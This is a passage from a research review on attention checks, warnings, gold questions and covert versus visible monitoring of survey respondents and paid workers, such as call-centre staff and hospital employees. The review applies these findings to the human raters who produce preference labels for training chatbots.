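| Clifford and Jerit, 2015 (audit) | Data possibly not used | Pass rates, by 28 and 15 points; time spent; fewer skipped questions |
| Bowling, Gibson and colleagues, 2021 | Loss of credit | People became careless later in the survey |
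| Toich and colleagues, 2022 | Loss of payment or credit, further penalties | Nothing |
| Brühlmann and colleagues, 2024 (reading only) | Loss of payment, further penalties | Nothing |

Most of the warnings improved at least one measure, but the teams measured different things, and a team with many measures has more chances to find an improvement. The two experiments with the most severe threats found no improvement.

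Asking people for a promise seems to work less well than warning them. In *Evaluating methods to prevent and detect inattentive respondents in web surveys*, Olbrich, Sakshaug and Lewandowski (2024) asked people at the start of a survey to commit to giving high-quality answers, which had no effect on any of the study's measures of data quality. Similarly, Clifford and Jerit's commitment message helped people pass checks but didn't make them spend longer or skip fewer questions.

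A warning can also appear in the middle of a survey, when someone's answers begin to look careless. A 2019 experiment compared a threatening interruption, an encouraging interruption, an ordinary warning and no warning. The threatening interruption didn't reduce carelessness any more than the ordinary warning did, even though an interruption should reach people who skipped the introduction and proves to them that somebody is checking.

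### Why do the results conflict?

Whether a warning works probably depends partly on whether people read it. Clifford and Jerit's audit message ended with the question "Do you understand?", and Blackmore's warned students had to answer questions about what they had just read. At least three-quarters of those students showed in their answers that they had understood. The MTurk workers who could click past their warning weren't affected by it, while those who had to type it out did somewhat better. However, Meade and Craig's students had to sign a statement and were no more careful, so making people respond to a message isn't enough by itself.

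Experience could matter too. Brühlmann and colleagues suggest that MTurk workers have seen so many warnings that they have learned to ignore them. This would explain why a warning worked on students in 2012 and failed on MTurk workers in 2024. But Toich and colleagues found no effect among students either, so experience can't be the whole reason. The MTurk workers also still had room to improve despite their experience, since almost half of them failed at least one check.

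Blackmore argued that a warning works when it tells people both that the researchers can detect carelessness and that there will be consequences. She based this partly on research into people, such as job applicants, who fake their answers on personality tests. Dwight and Donovan had found that such warnings worked best there. Her argument also explained why the warning Huang and colleagues used in 2012 had worked and Meade and Craig's had not. Later results fit it less well. The warning that failed on MTurk mentioned both detection and penalties, while two of the milder ones seemed to help without mentioning any penalty.

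Blackmore's theory could still be right if the MTurk workers didn't believe the threat. Workers may know from experience that many employers never carry out such threats. Her own threat was empty, since she gave everyone credit whether or not they passed the quiz, but her two questions tested only whether students understood the warning, not whether they believed it. An experimenter could test belief by asking people afterwards how likely they had thought they were to be caught.

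The same wording can also have very different effects. Clifford and Jerit based their audit message on an earlier version of Berinsky and colleagues' paper. Berinsky and colleagues' warning raised pass rates by 8 points, while the audit message raised them by 28 points on one check and 15 on the country check. The choice of check accounts for some of this variation. Olbrich and colleagues found that 16.8 percentage points more people failed an attention check when it told them to leave the item blank than when it told them to select a particular answer, a bigger difference than the audit message made on the country check.

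### Passing checks and answering well

A person can become better at passing checks without becoming more careful. Suppose a rater labels 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, 50 of which are gold questions. The rater reads 60% of the pairs properly and clicks at random on the rest. The rater would get about 40 of the 50 gold questions right, 30 by reading and about 10 by luck.

The developer then announces that it already knows the right answer to some of the pairs. The rater starts looking out for pairs in which one answer is obviously bad, and reads all of those properly. If every gold question is like this, the rater's score rises from 40 to 50. The developer would conclude that the warning had eliminated carelessness, but the rater would still be clicking at random on 40% of the ordinary pairs, which are the ones used to train the model.

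Blackmore's results partly fit this pattern. Her warned students did better on instructed items, on absurd statements such as "I can run two miles in two minutes", and on the quiz, and they reported being more diligent. The quiz asked about memorable statements in the survey, such as one about eating a live goldfish for a dare, so students who expected a quiz could have looked out for things worth remembering. The warned students did not do significantly better on statistical measures of consistency, long runs of identical answers or response time. Correlations between the questionnaire's scales, which careless answers can distort, were also about the same in both groups.

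Blackmore's alternative explanation was that each statistical measure catches only one type of carelessness, either random or repeated answers, whereas the checks catch both. All ten measures moved in the right direction, and she had only eight pairs of opposite questions when experts recommend about 30. Her experiment may therefore have been too small to show a real improvement in the rest of the survey.

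Other experiments suggest that warnings make people more careful, or lead careless people to drop out, rather than merely teaching people to spot checks. Huang and colleagues' warning in 2012 made answers more consistent, and it is hard to answer opposite questions consistently without reading them. The MTurk workers who typed out the warning also became more consistent, while their improvement on the attention checks was too small to rule out chance.

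People may improve at whatever the warning leads them to expect. When Clifford and Jerit told people to expect simple questions that tested their reading, many more passed them. Students did better on a quiz when Blackmore told them about it. Huang and colleagues mentioned only statistical methods, which gave students nothing in particular to look for, so the safest response was to answer everything properly. If that is right, a developer should tell supervisors that it checks their work but be vague about how. But the pattern rests on only a few experiments, none designed to test it. The MTurk warning was also vague, and it failed when people could click past it.

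More attention doesn't always improve the data. Fuller, Simmering and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of attentiveness interventions on survey data*, tested several ways of making people attentive, in a laboratory and outside it, and tracked mouse movements and whether people played the instructional video. The interventions had some effect on attention but made no difference to common method variance, the tendency for answers to be related just because people gave them all in the same questionnaire.

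The best test is to compare people's answers with something outside the survey, as Clifford and Jerit did with the voting records. In a 2021 experiment, 231 people filled in a questionnaire of about 400 items, and someone who knew each person well also answered questions about them. Warnings didn't significantly reduce carelessness, and there was only limited evidence that they made the answers more accurate. The procedure may have screened out careless people before the survey began, leaving little for the warning to improve.

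For preference labels, the equivalent would be an audit of ordinary pairs. A developer could warn a random half of its raters, have experts who don't know which raters were warned judge a sample of each rater's labels on ordinary pairs, and count how many people left each group. If the warned raters scored higher on gold questions but not in the audit, they would only have become better at passing checks.

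Experts recommend warnings despite the mixed evidence. A warning takes almost no effort to add, and there are ethical reasons to tell people about checks even if it doesn't change their behaviour. Bowling and colleagues think the most promising methods penalise carelessness or reward attention, for example with a gift card for everyone whose answers show no signs of carelessness. However, an earlier review by Ward and Meade concluded that rewards worked less well than warnings. For surveys of employees and customers, Bowling and colleagues advise against stern warnings and suggest telling people that someone will monitor how attentive they are. They also recommend keeping the task short, because people tire and become careless. Bowling, Gibson and colleagues' 2021 result suggests that a warning can delay this, but they tested it within a single questionnaire, and raters may work on the same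 project for weeks.

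## Do attention checks change the answers they are meant to protect?

Attention checks can change how people answer afterwards, mainly on problems where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Experiments with ordinary opinion questions have found little or no change. Removing the people who fail also distorts the results, because some groups fail more often than others.

Reactivity is a change in people's answers caused by a check or by knowing about it. People can recognize even a covert check, and they also learn from an instructional manipulation check that some questions contain traps. This may have helped the unwarned group in Clifford and Jerit's survey, who did much better on the second check than on the first.

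Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, point out that if attention checks change people's answers, they would mostly change those of careful people, because careless people don't notice the checks. Careful people are also the ones whose answers researchers keep. Random clicking tends to average out in a large sample, but if a check pushes all the careful people in the same direction, collecting more data won't remove the bias.

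### Harder thinking after a trap question

The main evidence that attention checks change people's answers comes from Hauser and Schwarz (2015), *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*. In each of two online experiments, people answered an instructional manipulation check and did a reasoning task, in random order. The check seemed to ask which sports they played, but its text told them to choose "other" and type "I read the instructions".

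The first experiment used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of maths problems with tempting wrong answers. One problem asks how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people think of 100. People who had already seen the trap question scored higher. The second experiment used probability problems, and people again gave more correct answers when the trap question came first.

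Hauser's explanation is that people think harder to avoid "potentially being tricked again" (Wadley, 2015, *Online survey researchers should be cautious with trick questions*). They also spent longer on the reasoning problems. According to Kung and colleagues, the effect was the same whether or not people were familiar with such checks, so experienced raters might react too.

A trap question helps researchers see how well people can reason when they try, but it will make people look better than they are in a study of how they normally reason.

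Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, argue that any check participants notice can make them wary, annoyed or distracted. One of their examples is an old experiment which found that people thought cartoons were funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile. When several laboratories repeated it, they filmed participants and told them the recording would show whether they were following the instructions. The effect disappeared. Another team then ran the experiment with and without a camera, and found the effect only without it. However, the difference between the two versions wasn't statistically significant, so the camera may not have been the reason the effect disappeared.

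### Why opinion questions changed less

A year after the reasoning experiments, Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues tested the same kind of trap on ordinary survey questions (*Prior exposure to instructional manipulation checks does not attenuate survey context effects*, 2016). They used well-known quirks in how people answer surveys, some of which come from low effort. For example, 49% of people said the government should make sure everyone has adequate housing when that option came first, but only 36% did when it came second.

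Other quirks arise because respondents look for clues about what a question means. The researchers asked people whether they supported a nonexistent "Data Sharing Act". Support was 47% when the previous question was about Google letting users control their data, and 9% when it was about the government collecting people's private emails.

If a trap question makes people more careful, it should weaken the first kind of quirk. It could strengthen the second kind, because careful readers notice more clues, or weaken it, because people who feel tricked may stop trusting the clues. Hauser and colleagues ran 12 of these tests in two surveys of 1,195 MTurk workers in total, placing the trap question either before or after the other questions. Its position seemed to matter in only one test, which asked how important television was in people's lives, and that result could easily have been due to chance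 (*p* = 0.075).

The researchers calculated an 82% to 98% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.3, but those figures are for a simple difference between two groups. Most of the tests examined whether the trap changed the size of a quirk, and detecting a change of that size takes about four times as many people. The surveys are therefore better evidence against large changes than against modest ones.

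Kung and colleagues also found no clear effect. In two experiments with 816 MTurk workers, they used a 24-item questionnaire about behaviour at work, with items such as "Helps others who have been absent". In the first experiment, people whose questionnaire included two instructed response items scored an average of 5.64 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for people who saw no checks (*d* = 0.14). In the second, some people answered an instructional manipulation check before the questionnaire, and the two groups averaged 5.33 and 5.29 (*d* = 0.05). Neither difference was statistically significant, although experiments of this size could easily miss an effect as small as 0.14.

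The team also tested whether people understood the questionnaire the same way with and without checks, by comparing how the items related to the qualities they were supposed to measure. This relationship differed for only one item, and only in the first experiment.

Hauser and colleagues think the type of task explains the conflicting results. A person who becomes suspicious of the widget problem can work through it again and discover that 100 is wrong. Suspicion helps less with a question about government housing, which has no hidden right answer. Kung and colleagues add that their questionnaire was simple and mostly about concrete actions, such as not taking extra breaks, which left people little to overthink. They suspect that checks could have more effect on answers to complex or ambiguous questions. Both explanations fit the results, but neither team tested its own.

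### Do people resent being checked?

Some researchers worry that attention checks insult people and make them try less hard. Shamon and Berning (2020), in *Attention Check Items and Instructions in Online Surveys*, found no sign of this in two German samples, one from a commercial panel that paid people €1 for the survey and one from a panel of unpaid volunteers. A random part of each sample received four checks with a short explanation, such as "to show that you have read this sentence". Part of the paid sample received the same checks without the explanation.

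| Group | Quit before the end | Measurement quality (0 to 1) | Self-reported care in reading questions (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, no checks | 12.7% | 0.565 | 4.98 |
| Paid, unexplained checks | 11.3% | 0.570 | 5.02 |
| Paid, explained checks | 9.8% | 0.577 | 5.35 |
| Unpaid, no checks | 24.5% | 0.632 | 4.73 |
| Unpaid, explained checks | 16.0% | 0.667 | 5.05 |

Measurement quality is how much of the variation in people's answers comes from their opinions rather than from random error or the format of the question. Shamon and Berning estimated it by asking about each of three related opinions in three formats. Quality was slightly higher in the groups with attention checks, but the researchers didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

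The volunteers who received checks were significantly less likely to quit, especially if the topic didn't interest them. This makes it harder to attribute the checked group's better measurement quality to dropouts. If the people who quit were the least motivated, the group without checks lost more of them and should have ended up with better answers.

Explained checks also made people in both samples report reading the questions more carefully, while unexplained checks made almost no difference. People who remembered passing a check may simply have rated themselves more highly. Still, the explanation did no visible harm, and Rettig and Blom cite another experiment in which better explaining why researchers use attention checks made people more likely to comply with them.

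In *It's a Trap!*, Muller, Thomas and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,539 members of a US panel that recruits by random sampling. They gave some respondents two instructed response items and asked for their reactions. Among people who passed the first item, 72% said their reaction was neutral, 20% positive and 8% negative. Checks therefore probably annoy only a few people.

### Who disappears when researchers remove people who fail?

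A check can also change the results without changing anyone's answers, if researchers delete the data of people who fail. Rettig and Blom tested 4,026 people from a panel of the German population, and 61% passed. The remaining sample would have looked somewhat different from the original:

| Group | Share of everyone | Share of those who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 29 | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Women | 48.2% | 51.6% |
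| Low education | 15.5% | 13.2% |
| High education | 33.2% | 35.8% |
| New to the panel | 43.9% | 48.0% |
| Using a smartphone | 21.7% | 23.4% |

Smartphone users were more likely to pass the attention check, even when Rettig and Blom compared them with people of the same age who used other devices. This is surprising, since one might expect people to read less carefully on a small screen.

Whether people passed the attention check depended heavily on how much text surrounded it. When the page contained only the instruction, 79% of people followed it, but when the researchers placed it within four paragraphs of text, only 41% did. People were randomly assigned to the versions, so many who failed the long one would have passed the short one. A researcher who counts everyone who failed as careless is therefore partly measuring the length of the text.

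The differences between groups were larger in Muller and colleagues' survey. Among people who hadn't finished high school, 23% failed at least one check, compared with 7% of those with a university degree. The failure rate was 24% among Latino respondents, 16% among Black respondents and 8% among white respondents. Excluding everyone who failed would therefore remove about a quarter of the Latino respondents but only a twelfth of the white ones. People aged 60 or over failed more often than younger people, whereas in Germany the youngest group failed most often, so a developer can't assume that the same groups will have the highest failure rates everywhere.

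Many of the people who failed a check may have been paying attention. Muller and colleagues asked everyone about their life satisfaction in two ways, and 10% of those who failed a check gave inconsistent answers, compared with 12% of those who passed. The fastest respondents failed most often, but nearly nine in ten failures came from the slowest 80% of the sample. Removing people who failed didn't make the survey more accurate. On 12 facts with known national figures, such as marriage and home ownership, the full sample was wrong by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 3.7 points for those who passed both checks.

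Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?*, studied exclusion on a much larger scale. They analysed 66 datasets from psychology experiments with 194,433 respondents, 40% of whom had failed a check. The checks came after each experiment, so they couldn't have affected people's answers in it.

Excluding people who failed the attention checks raised the average effect only from 0.05 to 0.06. The number of statistically significant results stayed at 57, with two studies gaining significance and two losing it. The people who failed showed a smaller average effect, 0.02, but 22 of the expected effects were still significant among them alone. The checks that best identified people who had missed the point of the experiment asked which version of a text they had read. People who failed trap questions hidden in long instructions responded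 to the experiments about as strongly as people who passed them.

*Careless Responding* argues that keeping careless data often produces false or inflated findings. For example, suppose two questionnaires ask about rare and unrelated problems. Careful people answer "never" to nearly everything, while people clicking at random score near the middle of both scales. People with a high score on one questionnaire will then usually have a high score on the other, so the problems will seem related. This is compatible with Lundmark and colleagues' results, because they compared randomly assigned groups, and random clicking usually makes such groups look more alike.

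*On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* explains when it is valid to exclude people who fail a check from a randomised experiment. Excluding them can bias the results if the outcome itself affects attention. In a study of a documentary against eating meat, people determined to keep eating it might stop watching and then fail the check, so excluding them would make the film look more persuasive than it is. Exclusion can also bias the results if something else, such as education, affects both attention and the outcome. This is probably common, and the article recommends adjusting the results for any such characteristics.

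### What could change in preference labels?

These experiments used surveys and reasoning problems, so applying their results to preference labels is an inference. Choosing between two chatbot answers can resemble either task. Suppose a user asks the widget question, and one answer fluently explains why it takes 100 minutes while the other says 5. The wrong answer feels right at first, so raters who had just seen a trap question would probably choose the correct answer more often.

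If the share of raters choosing the correct answer rose from 45% to 60%, a reward model trained on their labels would go from scoring the wrong answer 0.2 points higher to scoring the correct answer 0.4 points higher. A developer would welcome that change, just as Anthropic would probably have welcomed raters suspicious enough to click on the invented links.

Extra caution is less obviously good when the developer wants to know what people like. The survey results suggest that a trap question would hardly affect a choice between two birthday poems. But long answers with several strengths and weaknesses are more complex than those survey questions, and a wary rater might start looking for faults. If wariness made raters mark down jokes or confident statements, the model would learn to please people who read more suspiciously than its users do.

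It is also unclear how long the caution would last. In the reasoning experiments, people did only one task after the trap question, while a rater may label hundreds of pairs. A developer could measure the effect by giving trap questions to a random half of its raters and comparing how the two halves label the same pairs. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez say that running a study with and without the check is the only way to find out whether the check matters.

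Gold questions that look like ordinary work should affect annotators' behavior less than trap questions do, but the irrelevant answers in Meta's attention tests probably struck annotators as odd.

Excluding raters who fail an attention check may have only a small effect on most labels. If 70% of highly educated raters preferred answer A, but only 40% of everyone else did, 50.0% of Rettig and Blom's full sample would choose A, compared with 50.7% of those who passed the check. Although the two groups disagree strongly, the check changes their shares so little that the result moves by less than one percentage point, which matters only when two answers are nearly tied.

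The effect can be much larger when failing a check is closely related to people's opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues changed many majority verdicts by removing inconsistent raters, who tended to give lower harm ratings. Developers that want to represent the public could recruit replacements from the groups that lose the most people, or give more weight to the remaining raters in those groups. Weighting works only if the raters who passed have similar opinions to those in their group who failed. A developer could test this by comparing the two sets of raters' choices on pairs that both had clearly read, such as those where they gave a specific written reason for their choice.

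## How do paid workers behave when they know, or do not know, how they are monitored?

Paid workers often behave better when they can see somebody is checking, especially if they stand to lose something by making mistakes. Call-centre staff reported more false donations when their employer stopped telling them about failed audits, and hospital staff clean their hands much more often in front of an observer. But image labellers were about equally accurate whether or not they knew the pass mark, and Danish hospitals did about equally well in announced and unannounced inspections. This evidence is closer to AI supervision than the surveys are, because these people were at work, often for weeks, and some stood to lose pay or future jobs.

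### Showing annotators their mistakes

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann et al., 2021) tested visible gold on MTurk workers who drew a box around every face in a photo. Each of the 140 photos contained 1 to 14 faces. The score for each face was the area where the worker's box and the correct box overlapped, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes covered. A missed face scored 0.

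One group did the job with no gold questions, while another got a gold question about once every five photos. After each gold photo, workers in the second group saw the correct boxes next to their own and a count of the faces they had missed. The researchers also warned them that poor scores would exclude them from future tasks, though they didn't block anyone at this stage.

The researchers tried several other ways of improving the work too:

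| Version of the task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task, no gold questions | 73.7 |
| Pay matched to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Most of the pay given afterwards as a bonus | 59.5 |
| Photos split into jobs of up to three faces | 67.5 to 71.7 |
| Several workers adding to the same photo in turn | 55.6 |
| Visible gold with a warning | 75.5 |
| Visible gold with a bonus for accuracy | 74.7 |
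| Improved visible gold | 79.3 |

In the version that scored 59.5, the bonus replaced most of the normal pay, so the score doesn't show that rewards make people careless. For a photo with 14 faces, a worker was guaranteed only 4 cents and had to trust the researchers to pay the other 52 cents later. Hettiachchi and colleagues think workers were unwilling to do so much work without a guarantee. When the researchers instead kept normal pay and added a bonus for doing well on visible gold, the results were about the same as with the warning.

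The improved version had many gold questions at the start, then about one in every twenty photos after the first 50. A banner showed workers their running accuracy. High scores earned a bonus, and workers who kept failing gold questions could lose access to the task. The average score was 5.6 points higher than in the ordinary task, an improvement of about 7.5%. Most of the gain came from photos with many faces, which took the most effort.

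The ordinary task had no gold questions, so the experiment doesn't compare visible gold with hidden gold. Visible gold also taught workers how to draw better boxes, showed them that somebody was checking, and came with a warning or a bonus. Teaching may not be the whole explanation, because workers' scores declined over the course of the task when all the gold questions came at the start, but stayed steady when the gold questions continued. A clearer test would give another group the same warning and the same number of gold questions, but never reveal the answers.

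Selection may also have contributed to the gains, because many workers left after a few photos once they saw visible gold. Hettiachchi and colleagues welcomed this as a sign that checks drive some people away. Only 24 people did the ordinary task, and the statistical tests treated their many annotations as independent, so a few unusually good or bad workers could have produced the two-point gain from basic visible gold. The gain from the improved version is harder to explain this way.

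Visible gold questions need a correct answer to reveal, and preference labels often have none. A 2011 experiment tested social and financial incentives on online workers analysing the content of websites or texts. Workers gave more accurate answers when they had to think about how their peers would respond and had money at stake. A developer could use such a scheme without gold questions, as long as it told raters how it would score them. But paying people to anticipate their peers could teach them to hide minority opinions, which would have been a serious problem for a project like Meta's Community Alignment.

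### Telling workers the pass mark

Liu and colleagues predicted from their analysis of pay schemes that annotators who know the pass mark will do just enough to reach it. In an experiment that bears on this prediction, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016, *A Glimpse Far into the Future*) paid 1,134 MTurk workers to judge whether phrases such as "the zebras have stripes" correctly described part of an image.

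Each task had 58 judgements, 3 of which were gold questions. A worker's rating was the percentage they got right out of their last 30 gold questions. The researchers rejected a task if the worker's rating was below the pass mark, unless the worker had answered all three of that task's gold questions correctly. The pass mark was 70% for some workers and 96% for others. Half the workers saw their rating and knew the pass mark, while the rest learned only whether each task was accepted.

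| Pass mark | Average rating, mark and rating shown | Average rating, mark and rating hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| 96% | 95.2% | 94.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Workers who knew that 70% was enough to pass still got about 94% of the gold questions right, so they did more than the minimum the theory predicts.

This may be because the gold questions were easy. One described a picture of a woman in a white dress as "a very tall sailboat". Anyone who looked at the image would have answered correctly, so aiming for 70% would have saved little effort. A worker could also have skimmed the harder judgements without losing any rating. Workers had another reason to be careful, because rejected tasks lower an MTurk worker's approval rate, and this job required a rate of at least 95%.

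The pass mark did affect how long people stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see the 96% mark, 200 stopped after their rating fell below it. Almost everyone who could see the 70% mark kept going even if their rating dipped below it, and many later recovered to above 96%.

The people who left weren't necessarily careless. To keep a rating of at least 96%, a worker could make only one mistake in 30 gold questions. Someone who gets 94% of them right, the average in a pilot study, would make two or more mistakes in a run of 30 about 54% of the time. A strict threshold that workers can see can therefore drive away typical workers as well as poor ones, and here it did not clearly improve accuracy.

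Every group in the experiment knew that the researchers could reject their work. The experiment therefore tests how much workers need to know about a check, but it does not test how they would behave if they thought nobody was checking.

Hata and colleagues also examined work done over several months, which shows how accuracy changes over time in a way that survey experiments can't. Among workers who completed at least 100 image description tasks, average accuracy was 97.9% at the start and 96.6% at the end. On another task, workers' accuracy in their first five tasks predicted their accuracy in the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Hata and colleagues suggest that requesters can safely use fewer gold questions once they have identified good workers.

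That advice suits honest workers better than careless or hostile ones. About 7% of the image describers drifted into writing nearly the same sentences for every picture. Their descriptions were true, so they would have passed an accuracy check. A hostile supervisor could also work honestly until the checks became rare.

### A call centre that hid its failed audits

*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) provides the best evidence on what happens when workers stop seeing the results of checks. It studied an American company whose staff phoned people to ask for charitable donations. Staff earned more if they collected more pledges, so they had a reason to invent some.

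The company phoned a sample of donors back to catch invented pledges. It told employees about these audits when it hired them but didn't say how many calls it would check, so the audits were only partly disclosed. At the end of each week, it told employees and their managers which calls had failed and deducted those calls from the employees' pay. A failed call counted as suspicious if the number was disconnected or the person denied making a pledge. Calls in which the donor had changed their mind counted separately, since those were probably bad luck.

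In 1994 the company ran an experiment at 4 of its 16 call centres. It raised the true audit rate there from 10% to 25% but reported only some of the results, so the rate looked much lower to staff. Neither the staff nor their immediate managers knew about the experiment. The table includes the number of suspicious calls among 156 employees who filled in a questionnaire, just before and just after they could have noticed the change.

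| Call centre | Audit rate staff saw at first | Rate they saw later | Suspicious calls before | Suspicious calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0% | 32 | 11 |
| B | 5% | 2% | 41 | 54 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 17 | 28 |
| D | 0% | 10% | 81 | 124 |

Suspicious calls increased most at centre D, where staff saw no failed audits. Calls in which donors had changed their minds became less common there, so the increase probably wasn't due to worse luck. But centre D already had the most suspicious calls, and its staff may have been different from the start.

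The data from all 16 centres show the same pattern. After a week in which staff saw no audit results, there were about 3 more suspicious calls per 100 verified pledges than after a week with a visible rate of 25%. This is a large effect, because the average was only about 2 per 100. Visible rates between 2% and 15% had smaller effects, which did not change consistently with the rate, since 5% appeared to be worse than 2%.

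Nagin and colleagues also found that employees at centre D who had at least one suspicious call go unreported averaged 5.3 suspicious calls the following week, compared with 0.7 for everyone else. This comparison proves little by itself, because a habitual cheat would have many suspicious calls in both weeks. A better estimate compared each employee's calls at different times, using the visible audit rates the company had assigned to each centre. It suggested that each unreported suspicious call led to about 0.7 more the next week.

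A covert check can detect cheating very well without deterring it. The company was checking more calls than before and finding the false pledges, but the extra audits did not discourage cheating at centre D because nobody there could see them.

Staff also worked out quickly that something had changed. Nagin and colleagues estimated that at an audit rate of 10%, an employee who made up four pledges a week would have about a 25% chance of seeing no failed audits that week. A week without one would therefore seem like luck. But if three such employees compared notes and found that none of them had been caught, they would know that the chance of this was less than 2%.

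Most of the employees sampled at centre D didn't take advantage of the change, though 16 of the 39 had more suspicious calls after it. Employees' attitudes to the company seemed to matter. Among those with a poor opinion of it, each unreported call was followed by 1.6 more suspicious calls the next week, compared with 0.9 among those with a better opinion. This may mean that treating people fairly reduces cheating, but people inclined to cheat may also be inclined to dislike their employer.

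Employees who thought it would be hard to find another job as good as their current one responded more strongly to getting away with misconduct, although the usual economic theory predicts that they would be the most cautious. Nagin and colleagues speculated that some of them had poor job prospects because they had trouble controlling their impulses.

### Hand washing with and without an observer

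Hospitals have often compared open and hidden observation to measure how regularly staff clean their hands. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes a four-year study of two rooms in a São Paulo intensive care unit. When human observers and sensors recorded the same period, the humans found that staff cleaned their hands on 65% of the occasions when they should have, and the sensors found 71%. When no observer was present, the sensors recorded only 40%.

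Since the two methods roughly agreed when used together, the sensors probably weren't just missing a lot of hand washing. But the sensors ran day and night, and human observers may have come when staff were less busy or better supervised, which could explain some of the gap.

Other comparisons have also found large gaps. According to *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, hand hygiene rates under open and covert observation differed by 7 to 16 percentage points in studies before 2009 and by 30 to 34 points in studies after 2009, when a stricter list of occasions for hand cleaning became standard. In a study by Hagel and colleagues, staff used the dispensers 21 times an hour when observed and 8 times when not.

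These differences are much bigger than most of the effects of survey warnings. According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, observation has a greater effect when people have many chances to comply, when they normally comply rarely, and when complying is easy. Hand hygiene is easy to comply with because anyone who notices an observer can immediately use the hand gel.

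Covert observation gives a better picture of normal behaviour, but it is hard to keep secret. *Compliance of Health Care Workers with Hand Hygiene Practices* cites a warning that staff will eventually spot secret observers who aren't part of their team. In a trial of reminder signs, *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, observers stood in the corridor with a cover story. They stayed for no more than 15 minutes at a time because earlier research had found that staff began to clean their hands more often after that.

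The American infection-control guidance *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene* recommends open observation for giving immediate feedback and ensuring that everyone complies during risky procedures, but advises against using it to measure how often staff normally clean their hands. A developer could similarly watch its reviewers openly when they approve especially dangerous actions by an AI agent, without treating those sessions as typical of their work.

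### Hospital inspections without notice

If people behave better when they know someone is watching, inspectors should find more problems when they arrive unexpectedly. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals (*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, 2017).

All the hospitals received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and expected the inspection during the two days before it. The inspectors came then at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12. Each team of a doctor and a nurse assessed departments on up to 113 measures, such as whether staff followed safety procedures.

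The hospitals that knew the date fully met 96.4% of the main standards, and those that didn't met 95.9%. After Ehlers and colleagues adjusted for the mix of standards, the gap was 0.6 percentage points and wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.5 points in the direction they expected to 1.3 points in the opposite direction.

That rules out the five-percentage-point difference the trial was designed to detect. However, the hospitals failed so few standards that even a small gap could matter. If unannounced inspections really found that hospitals failed an additional 2.5 percent of the standards, they would find about two-thirds more failures than announced ones.

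The design may also have made the two kinds of inspection too similar. Ehlers and colleagues had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect a hospital's accreditation, so hospitals that knew the date had no formal reason to prepare. There were rumours that managers had decided to do nothing, though the researchers couldn't confirm them. The other hospitals also expected an inspection, and some might have started preparing.

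Evidence from other countries is mixed. Ehlers and colleagues report that a pilot study in Australia suggested more organisations would fail with only short notice, but that research on the United States' switch to unannounced visits in 2006 was inconclusive. Australia nevertheless made short-notice inspections mandatory for all hospitals after a trial in 2017, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*.

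The Danish result is consistent with the research on hand washing. A nurse can respond to an observer within seconds, whereas a hospital needs time and a good reason to change its routines. Surprise probably matters most when people can easily improve their behaviour for the inspection and would gain from it.

### Can monitoring make people try less?

Some economists worry that monitoring reduces the effort people make voluntarily. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a game in which one person, the agent, chooses how much effort to make for the benefit of another, the principal. The principal can first either impose a minimum or trust the agent. Most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those agents saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

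Control can still benefit the principal if the minimum is high enough. Suppose half of a group of agents would choose 0 if left alone and half would choose 40, for an average of 20. If the principal imposes a minimum of 5, the selfish agents rise to 5, but the generous ones may feel insulted and drop to 15, which lowers the average to 10. A minimum of 25 would guarantee an average of at least 25, however insulted they felt. Kosfeld and Falk similarly found that the principal's earnings didn't consistently rise or fall as control became stronger.

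The effect has been hard to reproduce at its original size. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) repeated the game three times with 364 people, using the low and medium minimums. Their results largely conflict with the original ones. Control still had hidden costs, but these were mostly small.

How the principal imposes control may also matter. Another experiment, a game in which people could make informal agreements, did reproduce the hidden cost, but the cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both sides. A developer could try something similar by accepting obligations of its own, such as answering every appeal against a failed check within a week. Nobody in these experiments was rating AI output, so it is only a guess that this would help.

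*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes a field experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins. Monitoring improved the quality of their work only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but it made students much less punctual regardless of the penalties. About 10% of the students stole coins, and monitoring did not affect the theft rate.

This is a reason for developers to measure more than gold-question scores. Raters also do useful things that nobody checks, such as reporting confusing instructions or pointing out when both answers are dangerous. If they resented the monitoring, they might stop doing these things while keeping their scores up.

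A gold question is a milder form of control than the minimum in Kosfeld and Falk's game, because it doesn't force anyone to do a minimum amount of work. The surveys show little sign of widespread resentment, since most of Muller and colleagues' respondents felt neutral about attention checks. People who face checks every day and can lose their jobs over them may feel differently.

### What applies to people who supervise AI?

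Like the call-centre staff, preference raters do the same task repeatedly, can earn more by cutting corners if they are paid per item, and have an employer who can check only a sample of their work. They also learn from experience, so if a developer announces that it audits labels but nobody ever hears about a failed audit, raters may conclude that the audits are rare or don't exist.

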